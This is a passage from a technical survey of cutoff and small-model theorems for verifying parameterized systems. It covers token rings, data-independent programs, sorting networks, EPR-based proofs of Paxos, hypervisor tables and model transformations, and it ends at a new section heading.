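The proof by Aminof and colleagues is a recipe that also covers the earlier results. It uses what we can call a view, which consists of a network, k observed nodes and the node where the token starts. A view contains no processes, only the routes that the token can take. Two views are equivalent if they satisfy the same formulas about the token's movement among the observed nodes. The recipe works for any logic with two properties:

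- Reduction: if two views are equivalent, then for every template, the systems built on the two networks satisfy the same formulas about their observed processes.
- Finiteness: for each k, there are only finitely many views that are not equivalent to one another.

The proof of reduction starts with a run of the first system and keeps only the token's route. Because the views are equivalent, the second network has a matching route. The processes there can carry the token along it, while the observed ones copy the moves of their counterparts. This requires that no process can restrict the directions in which it sends or receives the token. Otherwise, an unobserved process on the matching route might be in a state that blocks the token.

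Finiteness is harder to prove for branching-time properties. Aminof and colleagues begin by marking each unobserved node with the set of observed nodes that the token can reach first from there. In the example above, x gets the mark {a, b} and y gets {b}, so the marks record the difference that the connection pattern loses. With k observed nodes, there are at most 2ᵏ such marks. For each further level of nesting, a node's new mark lists the sequences of old marks that the token can pass through before it next reaches an observed node. After d rounds, merging all nodes with the same mark gives a network that is equivalent to the original for formulas of depth d. For fixed k and d, only finitely many merged networks are possible.

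The cutoff follows by counting. Let m be the number of views, counting equivalent views as one. Suppose a property must hold for every choice of k processes. By reduction, whether it holds for a given choice depends only on that choice's view, so whether the whole network is correct depends only on the set of views that occur in it. There are at most 2ᵐ such sets. For each set that occurs in the family, pick the smallest network with exactly that set, and let c be the size of the largest network picked. If any network in the family is faulty, the picked network with the same set of views is also faulty, and it has at most c nodes. So if all networks in the family with up to c nodes are correct, the whole family is correct.

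The choice of c depends only on the family of networks, k and the logic, not on the template or the formula. For rings and k = 2, c can be found by hand. In a ring of two, both stretches between the observed processes are empty. In a ring of three, exactly one stretch is empty. In any ring of four or more, some pairs have one empty stretch and other pairs have none. This gives three sets of views, which first occur in rings of two, three and four, so c = 4. The starting position of the token adds more views but does not change c.

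### Bounds for rings, cliques and stars

Aminof and colleagues calculate c for properties that must hold for every choice of k processes:

| Network | Cutoff | Cutoff for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 2k | 4 |
| Two-way ring | 2k | 4 |
| Clique | k + 1 | 3 |
| Star | k + 1 | 3 |

In a ring, the largest collapsed network has k observed processes and one unobserved process in each of the k stretches between them. In a clique, all unobserved processes have the same neighbours, so a single unobserved process can replace them all. None of these bounds depends on d, the depth of nesting. In rings and cliques, for example, the second and all later rounds of marking merge the same nodes as the first.

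These bounds apply only to runs in which every process receives the token infinitely often. Every run in a one-way ring meets this condition. In a large clique, two unobserved processes could pass the token back and forth forever, and the observed processes would never receive it. With k observed processes, a clique of size k + 1 has no corresponding run, because its only unobserved process must send the token to an observed one. Aminof and colleagues show that cutoffs still exist without this assumption, but the explicit numbers may differ.

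The bound of 2k for rings also fails for properties that mix "for every" and "for some". For example, the property "there are two processes such that every process is one of them or next to one of them" has three quantifiers, so 2k is 6. Each of the two chosen processes covers itself and its two neighbours, so the property holds in a ring of six. It fails in a ring of seven, which checking only up to size six would miss. With ten chosen processes instead of two, 2k is 22, but the property holds in every ring up to size 30 and first fails at 31.

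An earlier paper by Khalimov, Jacobs and Bloem wrongly gave 2k as the cutoff for such mixed properties as well. Aminof and colleagues, who include Khalimov and Jacobs, correct this. When a property must hold for every choice of processes, it is enough to know which views occur. A mixed property also depends on how the choices fit together around the whole ring, and a ring of size 2k may be too small to show this. In cliques and stars, k + 1 remains a cutoff even for mixed properties. This holds in a clique because any k processes are connected to one another in the same way as any other k.

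### What the token may carry

Aminof and colleagues allow the token to carry a value, provided that a process with the token can always go on to send it with any of the possible values, and a process without the token can always go on to receive any of them. Processes may also change state according to the direction in which the token leaves or arrives, as long as they cannot block any direction.

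Aminof and Rubin extend the method to several tokens, which can represent mobile agents in a network or resources that processes compete for. They keep similar conditions on values and directions, and also require that any process that moves infinitely often also exchanges tokens infinitely often. They show that dropping either requirement makes the parameterized problem undecidable.

These conditions prevent a process from using the token to send a message of its choice. Namjoshi shows that if a process can choose the message each time, the problem becomes undecidable even for a one-way ring whose token carries a single bit. In *Parameterized Model Checking of Ring-Based Message Passing Systems* (2004), Emerson and Kahlon identify an intermediate class in which processes may choose the token's value, but the value can change only a bounded number of times during a run.

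For example, a token might carry a bit that starts at 0, and the first process that wants to be coordinator might set it to 1. Every later holder would then see that the position is taken. Although the bit changes only once, it passes information between processes, so the conditions of Aminof and colleagues would exclude this protocol. Emerson and Kahlon apply their results to protocols for leader election, in which the processes must agree on one process as leader.

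They prove that cutoffs exist for both one-way and two-way rings, and that the cutoffs for one-way rings are small enough to make the method efficient. In two-way rings, processes can choose which way to send the token. According to Aminof and colleagues, however, the theorems cover properties of only two processes in one-way rings and only one process in two-way rings. The template must also be deterministic, meaning that a process never has more than one possible move in the same situation.

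The cutoffs depend on the size of the template, as they did for disjunctive guards, because a process's internal state can now influence the messages it sends.

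## Programs that only copy and compare data

Once a token carries values that processes choose, the cutoff depends on what the processes do with those values. Many programs only pass their data on. A network link, for example, delivers a 64-bit message the same way whatever it contains. For such programs, we can fix the number of processes and vary the number of possible data values instead. A large number of values also makes model checking difficult. A 64-bit message has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so a buffer with room for two messages has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ states.

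In 1986, Pierre Wolper showed how to avoid the problem for data-independent programs, whose behaviour does not depend on the particular data they handle. Checking such a program with two or three data values often proves it correct for a range of values of any size.

### Three grades of data independence

In *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset*, Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe (2004) call a program data-independent in a type if all it can do with values of that type is input, output and copy them, and test whether two are equal. It cannot add two values, compare one with a constant such as 0, or test which of two is larger. The restriction applies to one type at a time, so a protocol can count its messages and still be data-independent in the type of their contents.

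Some theorems require a program to do less than this definition permits, and some authors permit more, so it is useful to separate three grades:

| Grade | Example | Replacements of data that turn a run into another run |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | A buffer | Any, even one that makes different values equal |
| Copying and equality tests | A cache that looks up an address | Any that keeps different values different |
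| Copying and order comparisons | A queue that serves the most urgent job first | Any that preserves which of two values is larger |

A replacement here must be consistent. If 5 becomes 8 in one input, it becomes 8 everywhere in the run, including the outputs.

If a program only copies data values and tests them for equality, only the number of values in the range matters. A program that handles the values 1, 2 and 3 behaves the same way if three names replace them. Lazić and colleagues prove this with a bisimulation, the kind of matching used to show that a ring of 1,000 is equivalent to a ring of four. The instance of size n is therefore the program with any n data values.

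Work on shared memory often defines programs that only copy data by what happens when the data values in a run are replaced. *Verifying Sequential Consistency on Shared-Memory Multiprocessors by Model Checking* assumes that renaming the data values in a run always gives another possible run, and that every run can be obtained by renaming from one in which all the values written to a location are different. *On Verifying Causal Consistency* (2016) uses a similar definition and proves that it is enough to check runs that never write the same value twice to one variable.

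Definitions differ on whether to allow order comparisons. *An expectation transformer approach to predicate abstraction and data independence for probabilistic programs* (2010) includes them, whereas Lazić and colleagues exclude them. Allowing them can increase the number of values a check needs. Suppose a program stores only the last value it received, and reports an error after 100 inputs in a row that each differ from the one before. Two values are enough to trigger the error, because the inputs can alternate between them. If each input must instead be *larger* than the one before, triggering the error takes at least 100 values, although the program still stores only one.

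### Colouring two messages

A buffer should deliver every message once, in order of arrival. A buffer with two slots, front and back, can deliver messages out of order if the programmer forgets to move the back message forward after a delivery. This buffer puts a new message in the front slot if that is free, and otherwise in the back slot. It delivers from the front slot if that is occupied, and otherwise from the back. Suppose messages 1 and 2 arrive, message 1 leaves, and message 3 arrives. Message 3 takes the front slot and leaves before message 2.

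A check with a single data value would miss this fault, because all messages would look the same. Wolper's method uses three values, which we can think of as colours. If message 1 is white, message 2 red and message 3 blue, the buffer receives white, red, blue and delivers white, blue, red.

Three colours expose every fault of this kind. Suppose a buffer that only copies its messages mishandles some sequence of them.

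1. Change the messages so that no two are the same. The buffer makes the same moves as before. Any wrong output was a copy of the wrong input, so it is still wrong.
2. Find the messages involved in the fault. *Checking Linearizability of Concurrent Priority Queues* (2017) cites a list of what can go wrong in a queue whose messages are all different. A message comes out that never went in, or comes out before it goes in, or comes out twice, or comes out although an earlier message has not. Each fault involves at most two messages.
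3. Colour those messages red and blue in order of arrival, and colour all the others white. The buffer again makes the same moves, and the fault is now visible in the colours.

We do not know which two messages a fault will involve, so the check has to let red and blue appear anywhere. The input is any number of white messages, one red, any number of white, one blue, and then only white. With three colours, the two-place buffer has at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 states instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸.

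Wolper wanted to make temporal logic more expressive. When the messages come from an unlimited range, a propositional formula cannot state that the outputs repeat the inputs in order, but it can state that blue never comes out before red, that red never comes out twice, and that red eventually comes out if it went in. For a data-independent buffer, these statements together ensure that the outputs repeat the inputs in order.

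The exercises for Spin, a widely used model checker, apply the method to a sliding window protocol. The sender may have up to three unacknowledged messages at a time, and sends them all again after a timeout. The receiver accepts only the message with the next expected number, and the numbers repeat after 3. The formula in the exercise requires that if red is ever sent, at some later moment the receiver has accepted red but not blue. The formula fails if the red message is lost or the blue one overtakes it. Checking that red is not accepted twice would take another formula.

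When several processes share a queue, their operations can overlap in time, so the order of arrival may be unclear. A history of such operations is linearizable if one can put them in a single order that respects their timing and in which the queue works correctly. *Efficient Linearizability Monitoring* (2025) proves that every queue history that is not linearizable contains two values whose operations conflict on their own. For example, 3 was added before 5 but removed after it. The paper uses this fact to check a history of n operations in time proportional to n log n.

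Stacks, which deliver the newest item first, have no such bound. The same paper proves that, for every n from 2 upwards, there is a faulty stack history with n values that looks correct when restricted to any n − 1 of them. Even for queues, one fault can involve many values. A process that tries to take an item may be told that the queue is empty. According to *Aspect-oriented linearizability proofs* (2015), this answer is wrong if the queue contained at least one item at every moment of the attempt. Different items may have been present at different moments, so two marked values may not reveal the error.

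### Calculating the number of values

Ranko Lazić proved theorems that give the required number of values for a large class of programs and specifications. Bill Roscoe applied them with FDR, a model checker that compares two programs, an implementation and a specification of the permitted behaviour. In the simplest kind of check, the implementation is correct if the specification can produce every sequence of visible events that the implementation can.

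| Implementation | Specification | Values needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only copies | Ignores which value appears, as in a check for deadlock | 1 |
| Only copies | Determines which value must appear, as for a buffer | 2 |
| Copies and tests for equality | May also store values and test for equality | B, calculated below |

The buffer shows why two values can be enough. Suppose it wrongly copies the ninth input to its seventh output. If the ninth input is 1 and all the others are 0, the seventh output will be 1 when it should be 0. This check needs one colour fewer than Wolper's because the specification stores the expected messages and compares them with the outputs one by one. Wolper's formulas do not store messages, so they need two marked messages to express order.

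For programs with equality tests, the threshold is

B = W(spec) + W(impl) + max(I, C).

W is the largest number of data values that a program has to store at any one time. I is the largest number that the implementation takes in during a single event, and C is the largest number that it picks in a single arbitrary choice. The theorem states that for every N ≥ B,

the implementation is correct with N values ⇔ it is correct with B values.

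Both programs must be data-independent, and the events so far must determine the specification's state. B is a cutoff in the sense of Außerlechner and colleagues, so ranges with fewer than B values may need separate checks.

Roscoe gives an example with two small connected processes. The first passes on a value only if it differs from the previous one, and sends its output to the second, which passes on a value only if it equals the previous one. Together they should never output anything. The specification only accepts inputs, so it stores no values. The two processes store one value each, each event brings in one value, and there are no arbitrary choices, so the threshold is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

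If the pair failed with a million possible values, we could translate the failing run into one that uses only three. At any moment the processes store at most two different values, which we translate into two different values from the three. If the next input equals a stored value, we use that value's translation. Otherwise, we use a free one of the three. A translation becomes free again when the processes no longer store the original value. Every equality test has the same result as in the original run, so the processes make the same moves and the failure appears with three values.

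Any threshold must depend on how many values the program can store. A program that reads 50 values and signals only if they are all different can never signal when the range has only 49 values. If a program can store an unlimited number of values, W is infinite and the theorem gives no threshold.

Roscoe's larger example is a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of some locations in a slower one. The cache only copies the stored data, so two data values are enough. But it compares addresses to check whether it already holds the one requested, and the slower memory stores something for every possible address, so W is unbounded for addresses.

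To avoid this, Roscoe checks a single arbitrary address. The slower memory must return the right data for that address but may return anything for the others. The specification then stores one address. If the cache has N places, the implementation stores at most N + 2 addresses: those in the cache, the one it is fetching and the one being checked. Each event introduces one more, so the threshold is 1 + (N + 2) + 1 = N + 4.

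The theorem does not cover the cache size N, because N is not a range of data values. Roscoe argues separately that the possible behaviour at any one address is the same for every cache size. Checking a cache with one place, five addresses and two data values is then enough, except that memories with fewer than five addresses need separate checks.

Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe later treated the whole memory as an array indexed by addresses. They check the program with infinite ranges of addresses and data. If a property of all runs holds for these infinite ranges, it also holds for all finite ones. The converse can fail, so for some properties the method may reject a correct program. For a simpler class of properties, they obtain a procedure that always gives the right answer. Their example is a memory that keeps three copies of everything and returns the majority value to tolerate one error.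 Their results exclude programs that can write one value to an entire array in a single step.

### Thresholds for Alloy

Engineers model software designs in Alloy, an extension of first-order logic. Its analyser looks for counterexamples within a scope, which limits the number of elements of each type, such as three servers and four messages. Engineers who trust a search that finds no counterexample make much the same assumption as those who check protocols only at small sizes. *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* calls this assumption the "small scope hypothesis". No algorithm can decide every Alloy formula, so no computable threshold can work for the whole language.

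Momtahan (2005), in *Towards a small model theorem for data independent systems in Alloy*, replaces the small scope hypothesis with a proof for some types in some models. The theorem applies to models written in a language closely related to Alloy. The model must be data-independent in a type T, which means that the only operations on variables of that type are input, output, assignment and equality testing. The theorem gives a threshold size for T. If the analyser finds no counterexample at the threshold, it will find none at any larger scope for T.

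The guarantee covers only the types that meet the condition. Suppose the design is data-independent in its messages but not in its servers, and the threshold for messages is four. If a search with three servers and four messages finds no fault, the design is correct for three servers and four or more messages. It could still have a fault that appears only with four or more servers.

### Sorting with zeros and ones

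Checking a program that compares values by order often requires many different values, but checking a sorting network requires only two. A sorting network has a fixed number of wires, each carrying one value, and a fixed series of comparators. Each comparator connects two wires and puts the smaller value on the upper wire and the larger on the lower one. Hinze and Martin, in *Batcher's odd-even merging network revealed*, describe such networks as data-oblivious because they compare the same wires in the same order whatever the input.

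By the 0–1 principle, for which *Sorting networks* cites Knuth's work of 1973, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every sequence of values. The proof uses functions that never reverse the order of two values, meaning that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). For any such function,

min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y)) and max(f(x), f(y)) = f(max(x, y)).

If x ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ f(y), so both sides of the first equation are f(x) and both sides of the second are f(y). The case y ≤ x is the same with x and y swapped. A comparator computes a minimum and a maximum, so applying f to its inputs has the same effect as applying f to its outputs. This is true of each comparator in turn, so if the whole network turns a sequence a into b, it turns f(a) into f(b).

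Suppose the network fails to sort some sequence a. Then in its output b, some value u comes before a smaller value v. Let f(x) be 1 if x ≥ u and 0 otherwise. This function never reverses the order of two values, so given the binary sequence f(a), the network outputs f(b). That output has a 1 where u was and a 0 where v was, so the network fails to sort f(a). Therefore, a network that sorts every binary sequence sorts every sequence.

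For example, take three wires, with a comparator on wires 1 and 2 followed by one on wires 2 and 3. The input 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1 and then 2, 1, 3, which is not sorted because 2 comes before 1. Replacing the original input's values with 1 if they are at least 2 and with 0 otherwise gives 1, 1, 0. The network turns this into 1, 0, 1, which is also not sorted. Adding another comparator on wires 1 and 2 at the end makes the network sort every input.

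A network with 16 wires has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 binary inputs. Without the principle, we would have to test all 16! (about 2.1 × 10¹³) orderings of 16 different values. At a million tests per second, the binary inputs take less than a tenth of a second and the orderings take about 242 days. The principle also covers inputs with repeated values. But it gives no cutoff in the number of wires. Checking a 16-wire network doesn't prove that a 32-wire network built to the same plan works, and each additional wire doubles the number of binary inputs.

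Checking binary inputs is also enough for some protocols in which processes must agree on a value, but not for sorting programs in general. Suppose a program sorts three values correctly unless they arrive in strictly increasing order, in which case it reverses them. It sorts all eight binary inputs, because none of them contains three different values, yet it turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1. This is possible because the program, unlike a sorting network, uses the results of its comparisons to decide what to do next.

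### One hidden constant

Suppose someone changes a correct two-place buffer so that it discards any message equal to 7919. The original buffer only copies data, so checking it with two values is enough. The theorem doesn't apply to the changed buffer, but the check with two values still passes, as does every check with the values 0 to n − 1 until n reaches 7,920. Random testing is also unlikely to find the fault. The probability that a billion random 64-bit messages include 7919 is about one in 18 billion.

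A programmer can introduce such a test by accident, for example by using the largest possible number to mark an empty slot, so that a real message with that value disappears. A known constant does less harm. *A unifying approach to data-independence* (Lazic and Nowak, 2000) extends the definition of data independence to programs with named constants, and a model checker can include those constants among the values it tries. An undeclared constant invalidates the calculation of the threshold, and the error does not show in the results.

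Testing can reveal that a program treats two data values differently, but it cannot establish data independence without trying every value. A checker can instead examine every operation in the program text, which is finite. In the language that Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe define, a condition can test whether two data variables are equal, but the language has no way to write a particular data value, so a program cannot test whether a variable equals 7919. *Verifying Sequential Consistency on Shared-Memory Multiprocessors by Model Checking* also relies on restricting the operations that a protocol description can apply to variables containing data.

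The restrictions must also cover indirect ways of examining data. Roscoe's rules forbid a program to count the values in a type, because it could then behave differently once there were, say, more than 100 of them. Anyone applying a theorem that permits only copying must also check for hidden equality tests. For example, if two processes can take a step only by outputting the same value together, they can proceed only if their values are equal.

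The type checkers of ordinary programming languages can do much of this work. In ML, a programmer can write the buffer for messages of an unspecified type. The compiler accepts the code only if it makes sense for every type, so it rejects a comparison with 7919 because the messages might not be numbers. John Reynolds's parametricity theorem proves that such code treats all values alike. *Type-based Declassification for Free* (2019) uses the theorem to protect secrets. A program that passes the type check can store secret inputs in its data structures but cannot inspect them until they have been officially released.

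The strength of the guarantee depends on the language. Java also lets programmers write code for an unspecified type, but every Java object has an equality method that accepts any other object, so code that compares a value of that type with 7919 still compiles. A type check can also reject programs that behave correctly. For example, a table that uses arithmetic on its entries to decide where to store them fails the check, even if its outputs never depend on that arithmetic. The method also needs a program text with typed variables, which a trained language model does not provide, so whether such a model treats names and values as interchangeable has to be tested by experiment.

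## Logical formulas whose counterexamples are always small

Data independence gives us a bound by limiting what a program may do with its data. We can also get a bound by limiting the form of the formulas that describe a system. One suitable class of formulas is named after Paul Bernays, Moses Schönfinkel and Frank Ramsey. For a formula in this class, we can work out how large a model we need to look for by counting the constants and the "there exists" quantifiers. Several tools use the class to prove protocols correct for any number of participants.

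### Deleting everything the formula does not name

A formula in the Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey class has the form

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y₁ … ∀yₘ φ,

where φ has no quantifiers. It may use relations, equality and constants, which are names for particular elements, but no function symbols. The theorem states that if such a formula has a model, it has one with at most n elements plus one for each constant. A model needs at least one element, so if the formula has no constants and n = 0, the bound is 1.

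To prove this, suppose the formula is true in some large structure. Then some elements can serve as x₁ to xₙ. We keep those elements and the ones that the constants name, delete the rest, and leave the relations between the kept elements unchanged. In the large structure, φ was true for every choice of y₁ to yₘ, including every choice from the elements we kept. For those choices, the truth of φ depends only on relations between the kept elements, which have not changed, so the small structure is also a model.

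Solvers usually search for a model up to this bound by replacing the "for all" part with a list of cases. Three named elements and two universal variables give nine cases, none with a quantifier. The result is a problem in propositional logic, so researchers also call the class effectively propositional logic, or EPR.

Function symbols break the proof. Let s(x) be the successor of x, and take the formula

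∀x ∀y: s(x) ≠ 0 ∧ (s(x) = s(y) → x = y).

The formula has one constant and no "there exists", so the bound would be 1. But 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on are all different, so every model is infinite. We cannot keep 0 and delete the rest, because the function needs a value at 0, then a value at that value, and so on.

A "there exists" that comes after a "for all" can also force a model to be infinite, even without a function symbol. An example is the statement "for every element there is a larger one" in a strict ordering. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula has a finite model, so no computable bound on the size of the smallest finite model holds for all first-order formulas.

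### Checking one step instead of whole runs

A run of a protocol can be arbitrarily long, but an inductive invariant makes it enough to examine single steps. A formula INV is an inductive invariant that proves a property P if

- every initial state satisfies INV,
- every step from a state that satisfies INV leads to another state that satisfies it, and
- every state that satisfies INV also satisfies P.

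By induction, every state that the protocol can reach then satisfies INV, and so satisfies P.

One example is a lock with a flag that is either free or taken. When the flag is free, any client may take the lock, which sets the flag to taken. A client that holds the lock may release it, which sets the flag to free. At the start, the flag is free and no client holds the lock. We want to prove that no two clients ever hold the lock at the same time.

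This property is true but not inductive. It holds in a state where client 1 holds the lock and the flag is free, but client 2 can take the lock in the next step and violate the property. The protocol never reaches such a state, so we strengthen the formula to exclude it. Let INV be "no two clients hold the lock, and if any client holds it, the flag is taken".

A counterexample to the second condition is a step that starts in a state satisfying INV and ends in one that violates it. The formula for such a step has three parts:

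- INV before the step uses only "for all", so it names no clients.
- The step names one client, the one that takes or releases the lock. For all other clients, nothing changes.
- The negation of INV after the step names at most two clients, either two that both hold the lock or one that holds it while the flag is free.

The check uses three names and no constants or functions, so if it fails with a million clients, it also fails with at most three. With three clients, INV allows five states: nobody holds the lock and the flag is either free or taken, or one of the three clients holds the lock and the flag is taken. Six steps are possible from these states, three that take the lock and three that release it, and all six lead to one of the five states. The four steps possible with two clients and the two possible with one also lead to states that INV allows. The other two conditions use at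 most two names each and also hold, so the lock is safe for any number of clients.

The earlier proofs about guarded protocols had to show that a few processes could reach their states without the ones we deleted. That step is unnecessary here because the check starts from any state that satisfies INV, however the protocol might have reached it. A system may also mix both kinds of guard, since a disjunctive guard names one more process and a conjunctive guard only adds a "for all". But someone has to find the invariant. If the check fails, the protocol may still be correct, because INV may be too weak or too strong.

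### Guessing the invariant from a small instance

Pnueli, Ruah and Zuck (2001), in *Automatic Deductive Verification with Invisible Invariants*, let a computer find the invariant. Their systems have any number of identical finite-state processes and some shared variables, b of which hold the number of a process. The method has four steps:

1. Compute all the reachable states of a small instance.
2. Work out which combinations of process 1's state and the shared variables occur in them, ignoring the other processes.
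3. Guess that the same restriction applies to every process.
4. Check whether the guess is an inductive invariant and implies the property.

The last step needs at most 2b + 2 processes. One is the process that moves, and another is a process that violates the guess afterwards. The b variables account for up to 2b more, because each can refer to one process before the step and another after it. If steps only copy existing process numbers into these variables, b + 2 processes are enough. If the guess is about pairs of processes, both bounds increase by one.

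Pnueli and colleagues try this on a lock much like the one above, with b = 0. The computer first generates a guess from an instance of two processes, that if the lock is free, a given process does not hold it. This guess is not inductive, because it permits a state in which two processes hold a taken lock. When one of them releases it, the lock becomes free while the other still holds it. The computer then generates a guess about pairs from an instance of three processes, that if one process holds the lock, the lock is taken and the other process does not hold it. This guess passes the check with three processes, so it holds for any number of processes.

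Their larger example is a cache protocol by Steve German, in which a central controller gives clients shared or exclusive access to a piece of data. While one client has exclusive access, no other client should have shared access. The protocol has both conjunctive and disjunctive guards, so Emerson and Kahlon's cutoffs do not cover it. The guess about single clients fails, but the guess about pairs succeeds, taking about 15 seconds to compute and 187 seconds to check. When Pnueli and colleagues add a variable that records which client last received access, the guess about single clients also works, using an instance of four clients and taking about 33 seconds in total.

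They also tried two faulty versions of the protocol. In both cases the guess about pairs was inductive but did not imply the property. The method therefore did not prove anything false, but an engineer could not have known from its failure alone whether the protocol or the guess was at fault.

The invariants are "invisible" because the computer generates and checks them without showing them to the user. According to *IIV* (2005), which describes a tool for the method, they are often unreadable anyway. Liveness properties are harder to prove because the proofs usually need a ranking, a measure of how far the system still is from its goal, and *Liveness with Invisible Ranking*, by Fang, Piterman and colleagues, explains that the small-model theorem doesn't cover such proofs. The paper develops separate proof rules for these properties.

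### Rewriting Paxos to fit the class

Users of Ivy, a verification tool from 2016, supply the invariant themselves, although later tools can learn some invariants from small instances. If a check fails, the user sees a small counterexample, changes the invariant or the protocol, and tries again. *Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) uses Ivy's modelling language to verify Paxos, a protocol that lets a group of computers, or nodes, agree on one value even if some of them stop and messages get lost. Google's lock service Chubby relies on Paxos.

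Paxos works in numbered rounds, each with an owner. The owner asks the nodes to join the round. A node that joins promises to take no further part in lower-numbered rounds and reports its most recent vote. Once a majority has joined, the owner proposes the value from the reported vote with the highest round number, or any value if none of them has voted. If a majority votes for the proposed value, that value is chosen. Any two majorities have a node in common, so a later owner cannot miss a value that a majority may already have chosen.

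The logic has no arithmetic and no sets, so Padon and colleagues replace the round numbers with elements in a total order, which takes four axioms that use only "for all". They replace majorities with a separate type of element called a quorum, and add the axiom

for all quorums p and q, there is a node that belongs to both.

Here a "there exists" follows a "for all", which the original class forbids. But the axiom can only require new nodes for existing quorums, never new quorums. If a formula names two quorums and one node, we keep these and add a shared node for each of the four ordered pairs of quorums (including each quorum paired with itself), which gives at most five nodes. If another axiom required a new quorum for every node, each new quorum could require new nodes, and the process might never end.

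Padon and colleagues find such loops by drawing a graph of the types. An arrow runs from each type under a "for all" to each type under a "there exists" within its scope, and from each function's input types to its output type. If the graph has no loops, only finitely many elements are needed, so a bound still exists and the check is decidable.

The natural invariant for Paxos has loops. Its central part is that if a value is proposed in some round, then for every earlier round, every different value and every quorum, some node in the quorum did not vote for that different value in the earlier round and has since joined a higher one. "Has joined a higher round" means that there exists a higher round for which the node sent a message, so an arrow runs from rounds back to rounds.

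Padon and colleagues remove this loop by adding to the protocol's state a relation that holds between a node and a round if the node has joined any higher round. Whenever a node joins a round, the model records that it has left all lower rounds. The invariant can then use this relation without mentioning another round. A second relation records which nodes have joined which rounds, but not the votes they reported. With both relations, arrows run from rounds and values to quorums, and from all three to nodes, but none leave nodes.

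The user then rewrites the protocol to use the new relations, and the tool checks that the rewritten version reaches the same states. The first attempt at an invariant for this version failed, with a counterexample of one node, two rounds, two values and one quorum. The new relation recorded that the node had joined the second round, but the state contained no matching message, so the owner overlooked the node's earlier vote and proposed a different value. Rewriting the proposal step again to look up the votes directly, instead of the messages that report them, fixed this.

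The same two relations were enough for Paxos and five of its variants. The proofs for Vertical Paxos, Fast Paxos and Stoppable Paxos were the first machine-checked proofs of those protocols. All the proofs cover the safety of the protocol designs, but not liveness or the code that runs the protocols. The approach cannot work for every safe protocol. The modelling language can express any computation, and no proof method is complete for such a language, so some safe protocols will have no invariant that fits the class.

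### One table entry for tables of any size

In security software, the part that varies in size is often a table. For example, a reference monitor, which checks each access against a security policy, may use a table of permissions with any number of entries. In *Scalable Parametric Verification of Secure Systems*, Franklin, Chaki and colleagues (2010) define a language for writing such monitors and the adversaries that attack them. They prove that, for policies in a matching temporal logic, model checking the monitor with a one-entry table is enough to verify it for tables of any size.

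Checking one entry can be enough. For example, suppose a monitor must keep every address in its table below a limit, and it reads and writes each entry without looking at the others. If entry 5,000 ever exceeds the limit, we can delete all the other entries and the operations on them, and the fault will remain. SoS-VO's *Software Model Checking Secure Systems* describes a version for page tables, which translate memory addresses and can have several levels. This version keeps one entry at each level.

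Franklin and colleagues apply their theorems to the designs of two hypervisors, programs that control how operating systems use a machine. One, SecVisor, is meant to let only approved code run with the full privileges of the operating system's core. The other, sHype, extends the Xen hypervisor to keep a virtual machine from accessing data belonging to two competing parties. The team proved sHype and a variant of SecVisor correct. Reid, in *Attacking, repairing, and verifying SecVisor*, summarises a study in which a model checker found two flaws in the original SecVisor design, both in the handling of memory pages.

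The theorem does not cover systems that its restricted language cannot express. Sinha, Sturton and colleagues (2012), in *Verification with Small and Short Worlds*, give examples, including a cache that finds entries by their content and a two-level page table whose upper entries point to lower ones. They also prove the SecVisor and sHype models safe by ordinary one-step induction, each within five seconds. The policies were therefore inductive without strengthening, and these two proofs did not need a special theorem about tables.

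Induction fails for the two-level page table because a lower entry may contain a forbidden address as long as the upper entry is inactive, and a later step may activate the upper entry. Sinha and colleagues track one entry at each level exactly and let everything else change arbitrarily. They prove that this simplified system can reach, within four steps, every state it can ever reach, so checking four steps covers runs of any length. Here the bound applies to the length of a run instead of the size of the table.

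### Programs that only add to their output

*Tractable Verification of Model Transformations*, which Levi Lúcio of Airbus published in April 2026, proves its cutoff theorem for a language called DSLTrans. A typical DSLTrans program turns a class diagram into the outline of a Java program. Each rule matches a pattern in the input and adds elements to the output, such as a Java package for each package in the diagram. Similarly, each property requires that a certain pattern exist in the output for every match of one pattern in the input.

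If a large input violates such a property, some match has no corresponding output. We can then delete everything from the input except the elements of that match, the elements that relevant rules may need, and any others the diagram needs to be valid, such as the package that contains a class. Rules never delete anything or test for the absence of an element, so the smaller input should produce no output that the larger one did not, and the missing output is still missing.

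The argument also requires that each rule match a limited number of directly connected elements, that rules run in a fixed series of layers, and that attributes such as names have finitely many possible values. For real programs, the tool replaces attributes that have infinitely many possible values with finite ones, and the result carries over only if the property does not depend on the distinctions this removes. The theorem does not cover properties that forbid something, because deleting part of the input may remove the forbidden element, and the smaller input would then no longer show the fault.

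One of the paper's formulas for the bound is

K = p(1 + (m − 1)rd)(a + 1).

Here p is the number of elements in the larger of the property's two patterns, m is the largest number of elements that any relevant rule matches, r is the number of relevant rules, d is the depth of dependencies between layers, and a is the largest number of extra elements that any element can require. For the property that every attribute in the diagram becomes a Java field, these values are 1, 3, 8, 1 and 5, which gives 102. Counting each type of element separately and leaving out irrelevant rules can make the search much smaller. For one property, the bound fell from 735 to 6, and the check took about six minutes.

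One step of the proof has a gap because it does not cover the case where deleting input adds output. A rule may refer back to an output element that an earlier rule created, and by the paper's definition it fires only if there is exactly one suitable element. A larger input can produce a second one, which stops the rule from firing, so deleting the extra input could let the rule fire and add output. In tests on twelve properties, changing the bounds by up to three in either direction gave the results the theorem predicts, but Lúcio leaves a machine-checked proof to future work.

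The benchmark consists of 29 transformations with 899 properties. The tool proved 552 of these (61%) for inputs of every size and found counterexamples to 345 (38%), many of which Lúcio had written to fail. The other two remained undecided after the ten-minute limit. The properties were written for the tool, so these results don't measure how many of the properties that engineers care about fit the theorem. Two artificial stress tests supplied 400 of the 899, and Lúcio reworked some of the others to make them easier to check. For example, the tool could not prove within 30 minutes that every attribute gets a method for reading it, but it took about ten seconds after Lúcio marked such methods in the output.

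## Bounds worked out for one system at a time

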